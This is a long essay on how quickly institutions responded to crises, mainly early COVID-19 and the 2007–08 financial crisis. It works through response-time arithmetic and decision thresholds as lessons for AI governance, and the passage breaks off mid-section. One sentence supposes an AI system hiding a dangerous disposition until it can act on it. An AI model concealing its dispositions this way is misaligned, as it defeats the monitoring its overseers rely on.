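# How Fast Institutions Have Responded to Crises, and What That Implies for AI

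## What response time is and when it is too long

In the study of crises, an institution's response time is the time between the first sign of a danger and an action that changes the outcome. Researchers in economics, epidemiology, flood protection and climate science have each developed ways to measure it. Response time matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many proposals for governing AI rely on institutions to notice trouble and change course. For example, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues for treating regulation as provisional and giving institutions the authority to adapt the rules to what they observe. On this view, governance can provide an ability to respond to surprises, though not certainty.

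If harm from AI is sudden or irreversible, whether a policy of watching and adapting can work depends on how long institutions take to respond and how much time they have. The first months of COVID-19, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the Chernobyl accident and the discovery of the ozone hole all left dated records of who knew what and when they acted, so we have evidence of how long institutions take. How much time they would have in an AI failure is far less certain. But simple arithmetic shows which response times are fast enough for which dangers, and this is useful to know before looking at the cases.

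### Adaptive planning

Watching and adapting is formally called adaptive planning. Planners choose measures that people can later change, and decide in advance which signals will prompt a change. The approach comes from research on decision-making under deep uncertainty, for which the American research institute RAND developed some of the methods. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. A plan based on the single best forecast does badly in such conditions, so planners look for policies that work tolerably across many futures, and include later adjustments in the plan from the start. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen,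 2018) describes how the Dutch Delta Programme does this for flood defences. The programme strengthens dikes and widens river beds now, holds further steps in reserve, such as a higher water level in Lake IJsselmeer, and has a group of ten experts watch for signs that those steps are needed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of methods from the same field on AI emergencies.

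Such a plan can fail because measures take time to study, prepare and carry out, which Haasnoot and colleagues call lead time. In their method, planners estimate when the present defences will stop being good enough, then subtract the lead time of the next measure to find the latest moment they can decide on it. A signal is useful only if it arrives before that moment. Dutch planners have time to work this way because the sea rises over decades.

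### The stages of a response

The timeline of any response has five points. Onset is when the harmful process begins. Detection is when someone first records a signal of it. Recognition is when those with power to act accept that the signal means a serious threat. Decision is when an institution commits to a measure, and effect is when that measure begins to reduce the harm.

Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, made most of these distinctions for recessions. He split a government's delay in counteracting a slump into the time it takes to see the need, the time it then takes to act, and the time the action takes to work. His account suggests that the measure an institution can adopt fastest may not be the one that works soonest. A central bank can buy or sell securities very promptly, while a tax change needs new forms and new instructions for everyone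 who collects the tax, and a public works programme takes longer still to start. But Friedman suspected, with little data to go on, that the order reverses once the action is under way, with public spending putting people to work almost at once and the central bank's purchases taking longest to have an effect. He also allowed that a stimulus could arrive so late that the economy was already recovering, and so add to the swings it was meant to dampen.

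Public health agencies now measure response time in a similar way. Reviewers who use the *One Health Timeliness Analysis Toolkit* (2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, record how long it took to detect an outbreak, notify the responsible authorities and start the response. For COVID-19, stopping the measurement there would have been too early. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, found a visible drop in British and Italian case counts only eight or nine days after the first control measures. The next week's patients had already caught the virus, and a British patient was typically counted only after incubating the disease, getting sick enough for hospital and receiving a test result. Daily confirmed cases in the UK rose about eightfold in the nine days after the government advised people with symptoms to isolate themselves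 on 13 March. Part of the delay was in detecting the effect, since infections may have slowed sooner. But hospital admissions lag infections either way, and those patients are the harm that officials were trying to prevent.

Response latency, or L, is the time from the first usable signal of a crisis until action changes its course. The start is harder to identify than the end. In Wuhan, the capital of China's Hubei province, a cluster of unexplained pneumonia appeared in December 2019. Hubei's lockdown began on 23–24 January 2020, and reported cases peaked about two weeks later. The response therefore took about two weeks if measured from the lockdown, five to ten weeks if measured from the cluster (depending on the December date chosen), and longer still if measured from the first infection, which nobody recorded.

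All of these are true statements about the same event. Critics tend to prefer the earliest trace in the archive, and officials prefer the day the committee met, so a response time means almost nothing without its start and end events. To avoid hindsight, a signal counts as "usable" if the people who had it could reasonably have acted on it at the time. People can still disagree about particular dates, but the stages make the four histories comparable, even though events such as a banking panic and a reactor fire have little else in common.

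Recognition can come long after detection, partly because the earliest evidence tends not to be the most convincing. Haasnoot and colleagues separate indicators of a driving force, such as sea level, from indicators of damage, such as flood losses. The driving force usually changes first, and with less noise. Damage also depends on many other things, but it persuades people. Leaders find the early indicator easy to doubt, but waiting for the persuasive one uses up part of the time they have to respond. The Delta Programme faced this problem with sea level rise. When there were signs that the water might rise faster and higher than its scenarios assumed, it commissioned more research but did not bring any works forward. That may well have been sensible with decades in hand, but it would be harder to justify for something that doubles every three days.

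### The arithmetic of growing harm

Suppose the harm doubles at a steady pace. Let H₀ be its size at the first usable signal and D the doubling time. When the response takes effect, L days later, the harm has grown to

H₀ × 2^(L/D)

Delay at each stage of a response multiplies the harm, and a day lost in committee adds exactly as much harm as a day lost in the laboratory. Pellis and colleagues found doubling times of about three days or less in most of the European countries they examined, before restrictions slowed the growth. With a three-day doubling time, a one-day delay means about 26% more harm by the time the response takes effect, and a one-week delay means five times as much.

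Now suppose there is a level, H∗, beyond which nobody can undo the harm. The time the harm takes to climb from H₀ to H∗ is the warning time, W:

W = D × log₂(H∗/H₀)

The logarithm just counts the doublings that remain. Watching and adapting can work only if L is shorter than W.

Suppose a crisis passes the point of no return when the harm reaches a thousand times its present level, which takes about ten doublings. If the harm doubles every three days, that point is just under 30 days away, and an institution that needs 30 days to respond will be a few hours too late. If the harm doubles every seven days, the point is about 70 days away, and the same institution will respond with about 40 days to spare, when the harm has grown about twentyfold and is about 2% of the limit.

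Other combinations give these warning times:

| Doubling time | Limit at 10 times present harm | Limit at 1,000 times | Limit at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| 3 days | 10 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 7 days | 23 days | 70 days | 140 days |
| 30 days | 100 days | 299 days | 598 days |

The table shows that warning time depends much more on the growth rate than on the limit. Raising the limit from a thousand times the present harm to a million times doubles the warning time, whereas making the growth ten times slower makes the warning time ten times longer. Pellis and colleagues make the same point about hospital beds, noting that the huge effort of doubling a region's capacity gains only three days. It is therefore most important to estimate the growth rate correctly, and early in a crisis people often get it wrong. The doubling times in Europe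 were much shorter than the early estimates from China. An institution that plans for a seven-day doubling time when the real one is three days has less than half the time it expects.

Mistakes about H₀ do less damage, but when harm is partly hidden, they are all underestimates. In nearly every place for which Pellis and colleagues had figures, at least nine days passed on average between infection and hospital admission. If cases double every three days, a count of hospital cases reflects an epidemic one-eighth its current size. An official who took that count at face value and expected 30 days of warning would have only 21. Undercounting at a constant rate doesn't change the measured doubling time, which is one reason the same researchers wanted officials to watch growth and delay more closely than the reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one case infects. R₀ helps officials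 judge how strong their measures must be, but not how soon they are needed.

A measure can be useful without stopping the growth. Suppose a mild measure takes effect on day 9 and stretches the doubling time from three days to seven. Three of the ten doublings have already happened, but the remaining seven now take a week each, so the point of no return moves from day 30 to about day 58. A heavier response that would have arrived just too late, on day 30, now arrives with four weeks to spare. This is probably the best argument for mild early measures, and it holds even when everyone expects them to fall short. The mistake is to delay the heavier response until the mild one has shown results. In March 2020, European governments introduced increasingly strict restrictions one after another, and the effect of each took over a week to appear in the data. When a restriction turned out to be useless,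 infections had doubled three times during the wait.

In *Climate tipping points*, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues define urgency as the reaction time to an alert divided by the time left to avoid a bad outcome, which is the same ratio as L/W. Once the ratio passes 1, they write, "we have lost control". They estimate that reaching net zero emissions, their reaction time for the climate, will take 30 years at best, and they think the time left to prevent some tipping points may already be close to zero. They do not conclude that acting is pointless. A response too late to prevent the loss of an ice sheet such as Greenland's would still affect how fast it melts, which could take ten thousand years at 1.5°C of warming but less than a thousand above 2°C.

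### Where the formula does not apply

Steady doubling is an approximation, and real growth can be slower or faster. The doubling time lengthens when an epidemic runs short of people to infect, or when frightened people change their habits before any government asks them to. A process that feeds on its own results can instead speed up, so a warning time that was right at first can be too long within days. The formula also assumes that harm stops growing the moment a measure takes effect. After the European lockdowns, household members kept infecting one another, and deaths kept rising well after transmission had slowed. H∗ should therefore be compared with the eventual peak, which may be several times the level on the day the measure takes effect.

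Some harms do not grow from a small, visible beginning. If an explosion comes with no usable warning, W is zero, and no response is fast enough to prevent it. Adaptation can only limit what follows. A reactor explodes in seconds, but people nearby keep receiving radiation for as long as they stay, so a response too late to stop the accident may still be in time to move them. Haasnoot and colleagues, who study monitoring, accept that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal. Protection against these events has to exist beforehand, either as prevention or as a trigger, a condition set in advance that starts a specified action when it is met. Friedman favoured taxes and benefits that adjust automatically in a slump because nobody has to recognise the slump first, so there is no recognition lag.

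Harm can also accumulate steadily and unseen. If a long-lived pollutant builds up by a fixed amount r each year, the warning time W is (H∗ − H₀)/r, which often comes to decades where a doubling harm would leave weeks. But W starts only at the first usable signal, and if nobody is measuring the right thing, most of the margin may be gone by then. Ending emissions also doesn't remove what people have already emitted, so the delay between decision and effect can last longer than everything before it. The chemicals that caused the ozone hole accumulated this way.

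An AI failure could plausibly take any of these forms, and which form it takes matters more than refining the formula. For a harm that copies itself across networks, the outcome depends entirely on how L compares with W. A system that hides a dangerous disposition until it can act on it would be much more like the explosion or the pollutant, depending on whether anyone had found a way to measure the disposition.

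### The cost of false alarms

Institutions don't act on every rumour as fast as they can, because needlessly closing schools, freezing accounts or evacuating towns does harm. Doctors often face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) works out how probable a disease must be before treatment becomes the better choice, and the same reasoning applies directly to institutions.

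Let p be the probability that a threat is real. Let C be the cost of acting when it is not, and B the net loss that the institution avoids by acting when it is, after subtracting what the action itself costs. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It therefore beats doing nothing when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C/(B + C)

*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm. A doctor should use it whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, the threshold falls to 1%. By the same reasoning, a precaution that does little harm can be worth taking against a catastrophe even when the evidence for the threat is weak.

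An institution that rightly acts on threats with a probability just over 10% will turn out to have acted needlessly about nine times in ten. People find this hard to accept, and critics will point to the needless actions. Some of the harm from false alarms should be counted in C, because a public that has sat through several may ignore the next one. C can therefore look negligible the first time a precaution is used and grow with repetition.

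One study suggests that people follow this calculation only in part. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, six imaginary cases of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and acute myeloid leukaemia. They varied the ratio of benefit to harm and, in the first case for each disease, told participants the threshold that the calculation gives. Fewer participants chose to treat as the ratio got worse, as the calculation recommends. But a model that combined the calculation with intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than the calculation alone, with an odds ratio of 1.75. The study was small and the patients were fictional, so it would be rash to rely on that number. Regret could affect decisions in a finance ministry too. An official who fears closing the banks unnecessarily more than closing them too late will want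 a higher probability than C/(B + C) before acting, and showing that official the formula may not change much.

The threshold also rises while people deliberate, because B is the loss that action can still avoid, and it shrinks as the warning time runs out. If the threat is real, p rises too as evidence arrives. An institution can stay slightly short of enough evidence for an entire crisis, and by the time the evidence is overwhelming, action can avoid little of the loss.

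### The value of waiting

The threshold rule compares acting now with never acting, but an institution can also wait, learn more and then decide. Economists have shown that waiting can be the best choice when an action is irreversible, even if p is well above the threshold. For example, a firm that builds a factory cannot get its money back if the market disappears. If it waits a year, it gives up a year's profit but can still choose whether to build. The value of keeping that choice open is called option value, and it is a reason to wait before taking any irreversible action.

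As a hypothetical example, suppose a threat has a 20% chance of being real, B is 90 and C is 10. The threshold is 10%, so acting now is worthwhile, with an expected gain of 0.2 × 90 − 0.8 × 10 = 10. If waiting a week would settle whether the threat is real, and acting then would still avoid a loss of 70, waiting is better. The institution would act only if the threat was real, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 70 = 14. If acting late would avoid a loss of only 40, the expected gain from waiting would fall to 8, and acting now would be better. In general, waiting is better when the expected damage from acting late on a real threat is smaller than the expected waste from acting on a false one.

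This is a serious objection to always moving fast, but it holds only when waiting yields information and the action is hard to reverse. Before a sudden event, the extra week may bring no information, and then it has no value. If the institution could call off its measure after a week, at a loss of 2 instead of 10, acting at once would have an expected gain of 16.4 and would again be better than waiting. This is why adaptive planners favor measures they can undo. Inaction is also irreversible when the harm has its own point of no return. Anyone who cites option value against an early measure therefore has to compare the value of the option that the measure would close off with the value of the one that the harm would.

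In Pauker and Kassirer's scheme, a doctor withholds treatment when the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats without more tests when it is above a higher one, and tests first when it is in between. The distance between the thresholds depends on how reliable the test is and what risks it carries. In a growing crisis, those risks include delay. If harm doubles every three days, it grows eightfold during a nine-day investigation. That growth narrows the range of probabilities in which investigating before acting is worthwhile, sometimes to nothing.

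## The first months of COVID-19

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the World Health Organization (WHO) set up at its member states' request, compiled the fullest record of the early response to COVID-19. Its chronology runs from December 2019, when doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia, to the end of March 2020, when nearly every country had cases. The Panel used two literature reviews, WHO documents and correspondence, and submissions it received, and experts verified the entries. Some entries follow events minute by minute, according to the Panel's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021).

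The Independent Panel's May 2021 narrative, *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, and a *Lancet* paper with the same title are both based on the chronology. In the *Lancet* paper, Singh, Phelan and colleagues (2021) compared the actions of governments and WHO with their duties under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting and responding to outbreaks. Many of them had worked for the Panel, so their paper is not an independent check on it. The dates are firmest for things that institutions announced, and it is harder to establish when officials privately understood what they were dealing with.

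### From the first notices to the global alarm

On 27 December 2019 a Wuhan hospital reported several cases of unexplained pneumonia to its district disease control centre, according to a Chinese white paper summarised in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*. On 30 December the city's health commission sent its hospitals two urgent notices about such cases. 30 December is a reasonable date for the first usable signal, because a public authority had by then decided to warn hospitals across the city.

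The notices leaked online the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. On 31 December a machine translation of a Chinese news report appeared on ProMED, an open website for early reports of outbreaks. Staff at WHO headquarters in Geneva saw it and told their office in China to ask the government to verify it. Chinese officials met WHO on 3 January, and on 5 January WHO alerted all governments through its official channel. By then Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen arriving travellers.

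The regulations give a state 24 hours to report an outbreak of international concern. BBC News (2021) reported that WHO still had no official notification on 1 January, and Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, told the BBC that this clearly broke the rules. He may well be right, but *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* explains that the 24 hours begin only once a state has determined that such an event exists, so a government that is slow to decide has longer to report. WHO then has to seek verification from the same government, and this formal procedure took up most of the time between the ProMED post and the alert of 5 January. The Panel concluded that such procedures belong to a time before news of an outbreak could spread online within hours.

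The longest delay in January was in establishing whether the disease spread from person to person. Most of the first known patients had been to one seafood market, but a substantial minority had not, which was a reason to suspect human transmission from the start. According to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*, an expert sent from Beijing announced on 11 January that the spread was under control, and Wuhan's health commission reported no evidence of transmission between people. Two days later, Thailand confirmed a case in a woman who had flown in from Wuhan. WHO kept warning that human transmission was possible but also reported that nobody had definitive evidence of it. Its regional office tweeted about limited human transmission on 19 January, and Chinese experts confirmed on national television the next day that the disease was spreading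 between people.

That was 21 days after the notices. Wuhan locked down three days later, on 23 January, when officials had counted 581 cases and 17 deaths. Until then the city had few restrictions on movement, and people travelled widely within China and abroad.

The Panel proposes presuming that a new respiratory disease spreads between people until someone shows otherwise. The threshold rule supports this for measures that do little harm if the disease turns out not to spread, such as isolating patients and warning travellers. Locking down a city of 11 million people does a great deal of harm, and it is much less clear that anyone could have justified that on 1 January.

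The strongest alarm WHO could raise at the time was to declare a public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC. The director-general decides whether to do so on the advice of a committee of outside experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, then travelled to Beijing, the committee met again, and he declared the emergency on 30 January. The Panel counted 98 cases in 18 countries outside China that day, while the situation report quoted in WHO's archived timeline gives 82 cases, also in 18 countries.

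Singh and colleagues judged that the notification, the presumption of human transmission, the declaration and many national responses could all have been quicker. If the committee had agreed at its first meeting, the declaration would have come only a week earlier, but most governments waited about six weeks after the declaration before acting.

### The lost month

On 4 February Tedros told WHO's executive board that 24 countries outside China had a total of 176 cases. By the end of the month 53 countries had cases, and a week later 93 did. On 11 March, when Tedros first called COVID-19 a pandemic, the reported total was 118,000 cases in 114 countries. About 81,000 of those cases were in China. The other 37,000 or so were nearly 400 times the number reported outside China on 30 January. Reported cases outside China doubled about every five days over those six weeks, though wider testing accounts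 for part of the rise.

On 30 January 2020, the World Health Organization declared a public health emergency of international concern, the highest level of alarm in international law. Few governments did much in response, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response later called February "a lost month of opportunity to contain the outbreak".

One reason is that the alarm required little of governments. Clift (2020), in *Coronavirus*, an analysis for the British think tank Chatham House, describes a PHEIC as a powerful signal that also obliges countries to share information with WHO. It did not require governments to test people, buy supplies or close anything. Few members of the public knew what the term meant, and WHO had used it only five times before. The first was for the H1N1 influenza of 2009, which turned out milder than feared, and critics accused WHO of overreacting.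 Clift suspects this criticism contributed to the late declaration over Ebola in West Africa in 2014. If he is right, an alarm that later looks false makes officials slower to sound the next one.

The regulations also try to limit interference with trade and travel, and WHO's early guidance did not recommend travel restrictions. WHO was therefore giving ministers an extremely serious warning while advising them to keep their borders open.

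Meanwhile, domestic case counts looked reassuring because health services were mostly testing people who had travelled, and so missed people who had caught the virus locally. Perhaps a fifth of those infected never developed symptoms, so screening for symptoms missed them too. In the United States, the first known patient arrived on 15 January and tested positive six days later. By the first week of March the epidemic there was doubling every 2.68 days, and the government declared a national emergency on 13 March, 52 days after that test. Many other governments acted only once their hospitals began to fill with people who had been infected days or weeks earlier.

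The word "pandemic" has no widely accepted definition, and in March 2020 it had no force under the regulations. WHO had delayed using it, partly because it feared governments would conclude that containment was hopeless. In the week after Tedros used the word, at least 16 countries announced lockdowns of varying strictness. Clift finds it hard to believe that the announcement had no effect, but accepts that nobody can show it caused the lockdowns. Italy had locked down the whole country two days before the announcement, and by then the spread was visible everywhere. Conditions in Italian hospitals probably influenced more governments than either WHO announcement did.

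### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom was among the countries that responded late. We know unusually well what its officials were thinking because a statutory inquiry, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, later questioned them and obtained their papers. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the inquiry's chair, retired judge Heather Hallett, examined the decisions of the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

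Britain's scientists responded promptly, and the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) held a precautionary meeting on 22 January, before Wuhan locked down. All four UK governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett too calls February a lost month, and she says the response should have sped up once advisers knew that China had many more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had spread beyond the country.

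Officials did not know how far the virus had spread in Britain, because testing capacity was small and surveillance was poor. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes how the health department also gave misleading assurances that the country was ready. Many people in government already believed it was, based on planning that was mainly for influenza. Because there were few tests, there were few confirmed cases, and nothing contradicted the assurances. People who believed the assurances, in turn, had no urgent reason to ask for more tests.

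On 3 March the UK government published a plan to contain, then delay, then mitigate the epidemic, with social distancing only if the virus became established. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than estimated and that hospitals might not cope. That day some of the prime minister's aides and advisers worked through the problem on a whiteboard, which is examined in the BBC's *Dominic Cummings*. One of them wrote that the existing plan would mean 4,000 deaths a day at the peak. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate if ill, quarantine their households and keep their distance from others. On 23 March it ordered them to stay at home.

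Hallett says that by the time of the lockdown ministers had no choice but to impose it, and she blames them for that. If they had introduced the restrictions of 16 March earlier, they would have had time to see whether those were enough, and the lockdown might have been shorter or, conceivably, unnecessary. She is more definite that, as things stood, the lockdown should have come a week sooner. Modelling links the delay to about 23,000 deaths in England. None of the four governments had planned for a lockdown, and the inquiry found that one was already unavoidable by the time they first considered it, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

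Ignorance explains much of what went wrong in the spring of 2020, but much less of what happened in the autumn, when testing had improved, scientists understood the virus far better, and advisers had been predicting a second wave for months. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on 1 December 2023 that he suggested England's regional tiers of restrictions in early September 2020, and that a cabinet committee agreed on 17 or 18 September to introduce them on 2 October. The government missed that date, and Hancock thought the top tier was too weak anyway. He had an interest in appearing as the minister who pushed for speed, but Hallett, the inquiry's chair, also found the tiers unlikely to be effective. She thinks a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened, and might have prevented, England's second lockdown, which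 began on 5 November.

The other governments faced the same wave. Advisers told the Welsh Government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and its two-week "firebreak" lockdown began on 23 October. Northern Ireland's ministers were divided and chose four weeks of restrictions, although their advisers had asked for six. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. But when the more contagious Alpha variant spread at the end of the year, all four governments kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas until infections reached a critical level, and the UK went back into lockdown in January 2021.

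By that spring, after about a year and three lockdowns in England, they had learned to respond better. They delayed planned relaxations of restrictions because of the Delta variant while vaccination continued.

### Countries that moved early

Thailand had activated its emergency operations centre by 4 January, nine days before it reported a case. Viet Nam's deputy prime minister ordered an urgent action plan on 16 January, and Singapore set up a task force of several ministries on 22 January, the day before it confirmed its first case. Taiwan is not a member of WHO, so it could not count on the organisation's channels (Su and Han, 2020, *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19*). Its officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December.

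South Korea moved fastest on testing capacity, which Britain lacked. On 27 January, when the country had four confirmed cases, South Korean officials asked companies to develop diagnostic tests, and the regulator approved the first on 4 February.

The Panel noted that most of the governments that acted on the first reports had been through SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) in 2003 or MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) later. That experience is the usual explanation for their speed, and in some cases it is easy to see how it helped. South Korea could approve tests quickly because it had changed its rules after running short of tests during a MERS outbreak in 2015. Taiwan built a national command centre for epidemics after SARS.

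Experience of SARS explains other cases less well. Canada had the largest SARS outbreak outside Asia, but Clift lists it among the countries that announced lockdowns only in the week after 11 March. Mainland China had more SARS cases than anywhere else, but took three weeks to confirm publicly that the new virus was spreading between people. New Zealand had hardly any SARS, but went into strict lockdown 26 days after its first case and kept its epidemic small. The early responders were also mostly near China and had many visitors from it, which would have alarmed their officials even without experience of SARS.

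Experience alone does not seem to make governments faster. British ministers had lived through March 2020 but were slow to act again in September. Experience can even slow governments down, as it may have done after the 2009 pandemic, which was mild and left the loudest complaints about overreaction. After their last outbreaks, officials in Taiwan and South Korea had set up a command centre with authority over other departments and a legal route for approving tests, and these seem to have helped. Memories of an outbreak give governments a reason to make such preparations, but they do not always make them.

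For wider evidence, the Panel reviewed 28 countries, which it chose to include the best, worst and median death rates. Those with fewer deaths per head had taken precautions earlier and used the time they gained to learn more and prepare. Choosing countries by their results makes patterns easier to find, but it leaves open whether early action reduced deaths or whether well-run governments tended to act early and also kept deaths low in other ways. The results date from early 2021, and Viet Nam, one of the successes, suffered most of its deaths later that year. The Panel also found that some countries that started late still did well once they had a coordinated response.

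### The genome, the test and the vaccine

Scientists worked much faster than governments. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, three days after the city's notices. Researchers elsewhere had no sequence to use until one became public on 11 January, so most of the delay came after scientists in China had sequenced the virus. Hospitals in Wuhan received a diagnostic test from the Chinese disease control agency the same day, and WHO published a protocol for a laboratory test two days later, on 13 January.

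Even with a published test protocol, governments had to find laboratories, chemicals and staff. British officials had a protocol in mid-January but still did not know in mid-March how many people had the virus. South Korea got tests manufactured during the same weeks.

In December 2020, about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, the United Kingdom became the first country to approve a vaccine and begin a vaccination programme, which Hallett rightly calls remarkable. But the vaccine came too late for the first two waves of infection and could not prevent the lockdown of January 2021, because vaccinating enough people took months more. If the harm doubles every few days, even the fastest vaccine programme in history needs some other measure to hold the epidemic back until it takes effect.

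### The charge of hindsight

Important events are easier to spot in a chronology than they were in the news in January 2020. The Panel warned its readers that calling the right course obvious failed to respect the "radical uncertainty" of a new disease. Hallett likewise accepts that ministers often had no good option and at first had little data.

A fairer test is whether any government with the same information acted sooner. Thailand, Taiwan and Singapore did, using press reports and WHO notices that were available to every government. In early January they opened emergency centres, screened passengers and made plans, all of which caused little disruption. Other governments can therefore be criticised for failing to take similar precautions and expand testing in February, but it is much harder to argue that they should have locked down then.

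Another problem with judging from a single disaster is that the record leaves out the clusters of pneumonia that never became pandemics. Officials who treated every cluster as the start of a pandemic would have been wrong nearly every time. We cannot tell from the chronology how many false alarms a faster system would have raised, or how much harm they would have done.

None of this excuses governments' delays in the autumn of 2020. By then they were familiar with the virus, had seen what delay did in March, and had been warned by their own advisers. Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser at the time, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that his most important lesson was to impose restrictions sooner, and make them stricter and broader, than anyone would like. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, agrees and adds that decision-makers should work out in advance how they will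 act on imperfect information.

### Reform since 2020

Between 2011 and the start of COVID-19, 11 high-level panels and commissions published 16 reports on pandemic preparedness, but few of their recommendations led to action. SARS, by contrast, had sped up a revision of the International Health Regulations. States had been discussing the revision since 1995, and they agreed on it in 2005 and brought it into force in 2007.

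The amendments that followed COVID-19 took longer. WHO's member states adopted them in June 2024, and they came into force in September 2025. They create a "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the PHEIC. Governments seemed to take notice when WHO used the word "pandemic" in March 2020, and the word now has a legal meaning. But a higher level of alarm would not have led to an earlier declaration in January, because the experts were divided over the lower one.

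Member states also decided in December 2021 to negotiate a new treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Its commitments include better surveillance, but it is not yet in force. States cannot sign it until they settle an annex meant to make countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines and drugs. After that, 60 states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

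Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and now aim to put it to the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). At a meeting in September 2026 they had still not agreed what a "pathogen with pandemic potential" is or what a country must do when it detects one. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. They have a point, because poorer countries would be giving up samples in exchange for promises, and a vague text would leave them with little. But one of the agreement's original negotiators warned that month against further delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). In November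 Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. If the states meet their new deadline, they will finish the text more than seven years after the notices in Wuhan.

National reform has also been slow. The UK government (2026) published its response to Hallett's report on 25 March 2026, six years and two days after the first lockdown.

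### The intervals, stage by stage

The table follows the response from the Wuhan notices to the PHEIC and the word "pandemic", and then separately to the British lockdown.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan notices, 30 December | WHO alert to all governments, 5 January | 6 |
| WHO alert, 5 January | Public confirmation of human transmission, 20 January | 15 |
| Public confirmation, 20 January | Wuhan lockdown, 23 January | 3 |
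| Public confirmation, 20 January | PHEIC, 30 January | 10 |
| PHEIC, 30 January | WHO uses the word "pandemic", 11 March | 41 |
| WHO alert, 5 January | First SAGE meeting, 22 January | 17 |
| First SAGE meeting, 22 January | UK reassessment, 13 March | 51 |
| UK reassessment, 13 March | UK advice on distancing, 16 March | 3 |
| UK advice, 16 March | UK lockdown, 23 March | 7 |

Wuhan locked down 24 days after the notices, and the United Kingdom locked down 84 days after them. Daily deaths in the United Kingdom peaked on 8 April, so its response latency was about 100 days if we count until the harm began to fall.

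In both places, officials took about seven-eighths of the time before lockdown to recognize the threat (21 of 24 days in Wuhan and 74 of 84 in the United Kingdom). Once they accepted how serious it was, they imposed drastic measures within days. The split between recognition and decision is less certain than the totals, because we tend to date recognition from when officials visibly changed course, which makes the decision look quick. The pattern did not hold in autumn 2020, when the Welsh Government took 18 days to go from its advisers' warning to its firebreak lockdown. In March, the United Kingdom had gone from reassessment to full lockdown in ten days.

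## The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008

Central banks began responding to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 on the day it broke out. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three investment funds because it could no longer value the American mortgage investments they held, and the European Central Bank (ECB) lent banks €94.8 billion the same day. But officials did not accept that emergency loans would not be enough until 13 months later, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. Congress passed a $700 billion rescue 18 days later, even though the House of Representatives had at first voted it down.

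Most of the dates come from the *Financial Turmoil Timeline*, which New York Fed staff compiled from official announcements and news reports. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, also publishes transcripts of its policy meetings about five years later. These transcripts record what officials said before they knew how the crisis would end, whereas much of what we know about ministers' thinking on COVID-19 comes from what they told inquiries afterwards.

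### How mortgage losses became a run

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone with a poor credit record. In the years before the crisis, American lenders sold many of these loans to banks, which bundled them into securities that gave investors a share of the repayments. Rating agencies gave many of the securities high ratings. Some investors bought them with money raised through commercial paper, which is debt that falls due within weeks or months, and they relied on lenders to keep renewing it.

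In September 2007, William Dudley, who ran the Federal Reserve's market operations, explained to its policy committee why investors had stopped lending. Highly rated securities had performed badly, and investors found the more complex ones hard to value, so they lost confidence in the whole class of products. Lenders who didn't know which companies held the bad mortgages had reason enough to ask for their money back, and anyone who expected other lenders to withdraw had a reason to withdraw first.

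Nervous lenders also shortened their loans, which gave borrowers less time to repay. On 10 August Dudley reported that many would lend only overnight or for up to a week. A company whose debt comes due evenly over 30 days has to replace about 3% of it each day. If lenders insist on overnight loans, the company soon has to replace all of its debt every day.

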